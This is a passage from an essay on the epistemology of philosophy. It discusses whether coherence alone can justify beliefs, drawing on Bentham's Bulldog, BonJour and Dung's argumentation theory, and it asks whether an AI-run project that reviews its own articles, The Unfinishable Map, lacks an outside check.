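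Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reasoning may only make beliefs more coherent and that a mistaken starting point could survive it, but replies that some bad intuitions have known causes. For example, people underestimate very large harms partly because they can't picture them, and a superintelligent AI might not have that limitation. This would help with intuitions distorted by a recognisable bias, but not where two unbiased reasoners start from different values. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers.

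### Coherence as the only justification

A coherentist would say that the demand for an outside check asks too much. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs, and that no belief serves as a foundation for the rest. On this view, science is in the same position as philosophy. A chemist trusts an instrument because its readings agree with other readings and with accepted theory, and nobody can compare their beliefs with the world without relying on other beliefs. A coherentist would conclude that a position has all the justification any belief can have if it has stayed coherent through every criticism that people and machines could devise.

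This is a good answer to anyone who rejects philosophical conclusions merely because they are uncertain, but a less convincing defence of a system that reviews its own work. As Bricman and colleagues explain, the philosopher Laurence BonJour wanted beliefs to fit with observations as well as with each other. The chemist doesn't choose what the instrument will read, so a reading can contradict a coherent theory. In The Unfinishable Map, the agents write the articles, most of the objections and the replies, and the commitments are exempt. Moral intuitions, which people don't choose either, might serve as observations if they respond to moral truth much as an instrument responds to a chemical, but whether they do is part of what philosophers dispute.

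Coherentists must also accept that rival positions can both be justified, as A and B are in Dung's theory. This involves no contradiction, because a position can be justified without being true. One could go further and define truth as whatever would survive all possible criticism. Even then, any real procedure stops after a finite number of rounds, so its operators would still have to estimate whether the surviving answer would withstand objections that nobody has raised.
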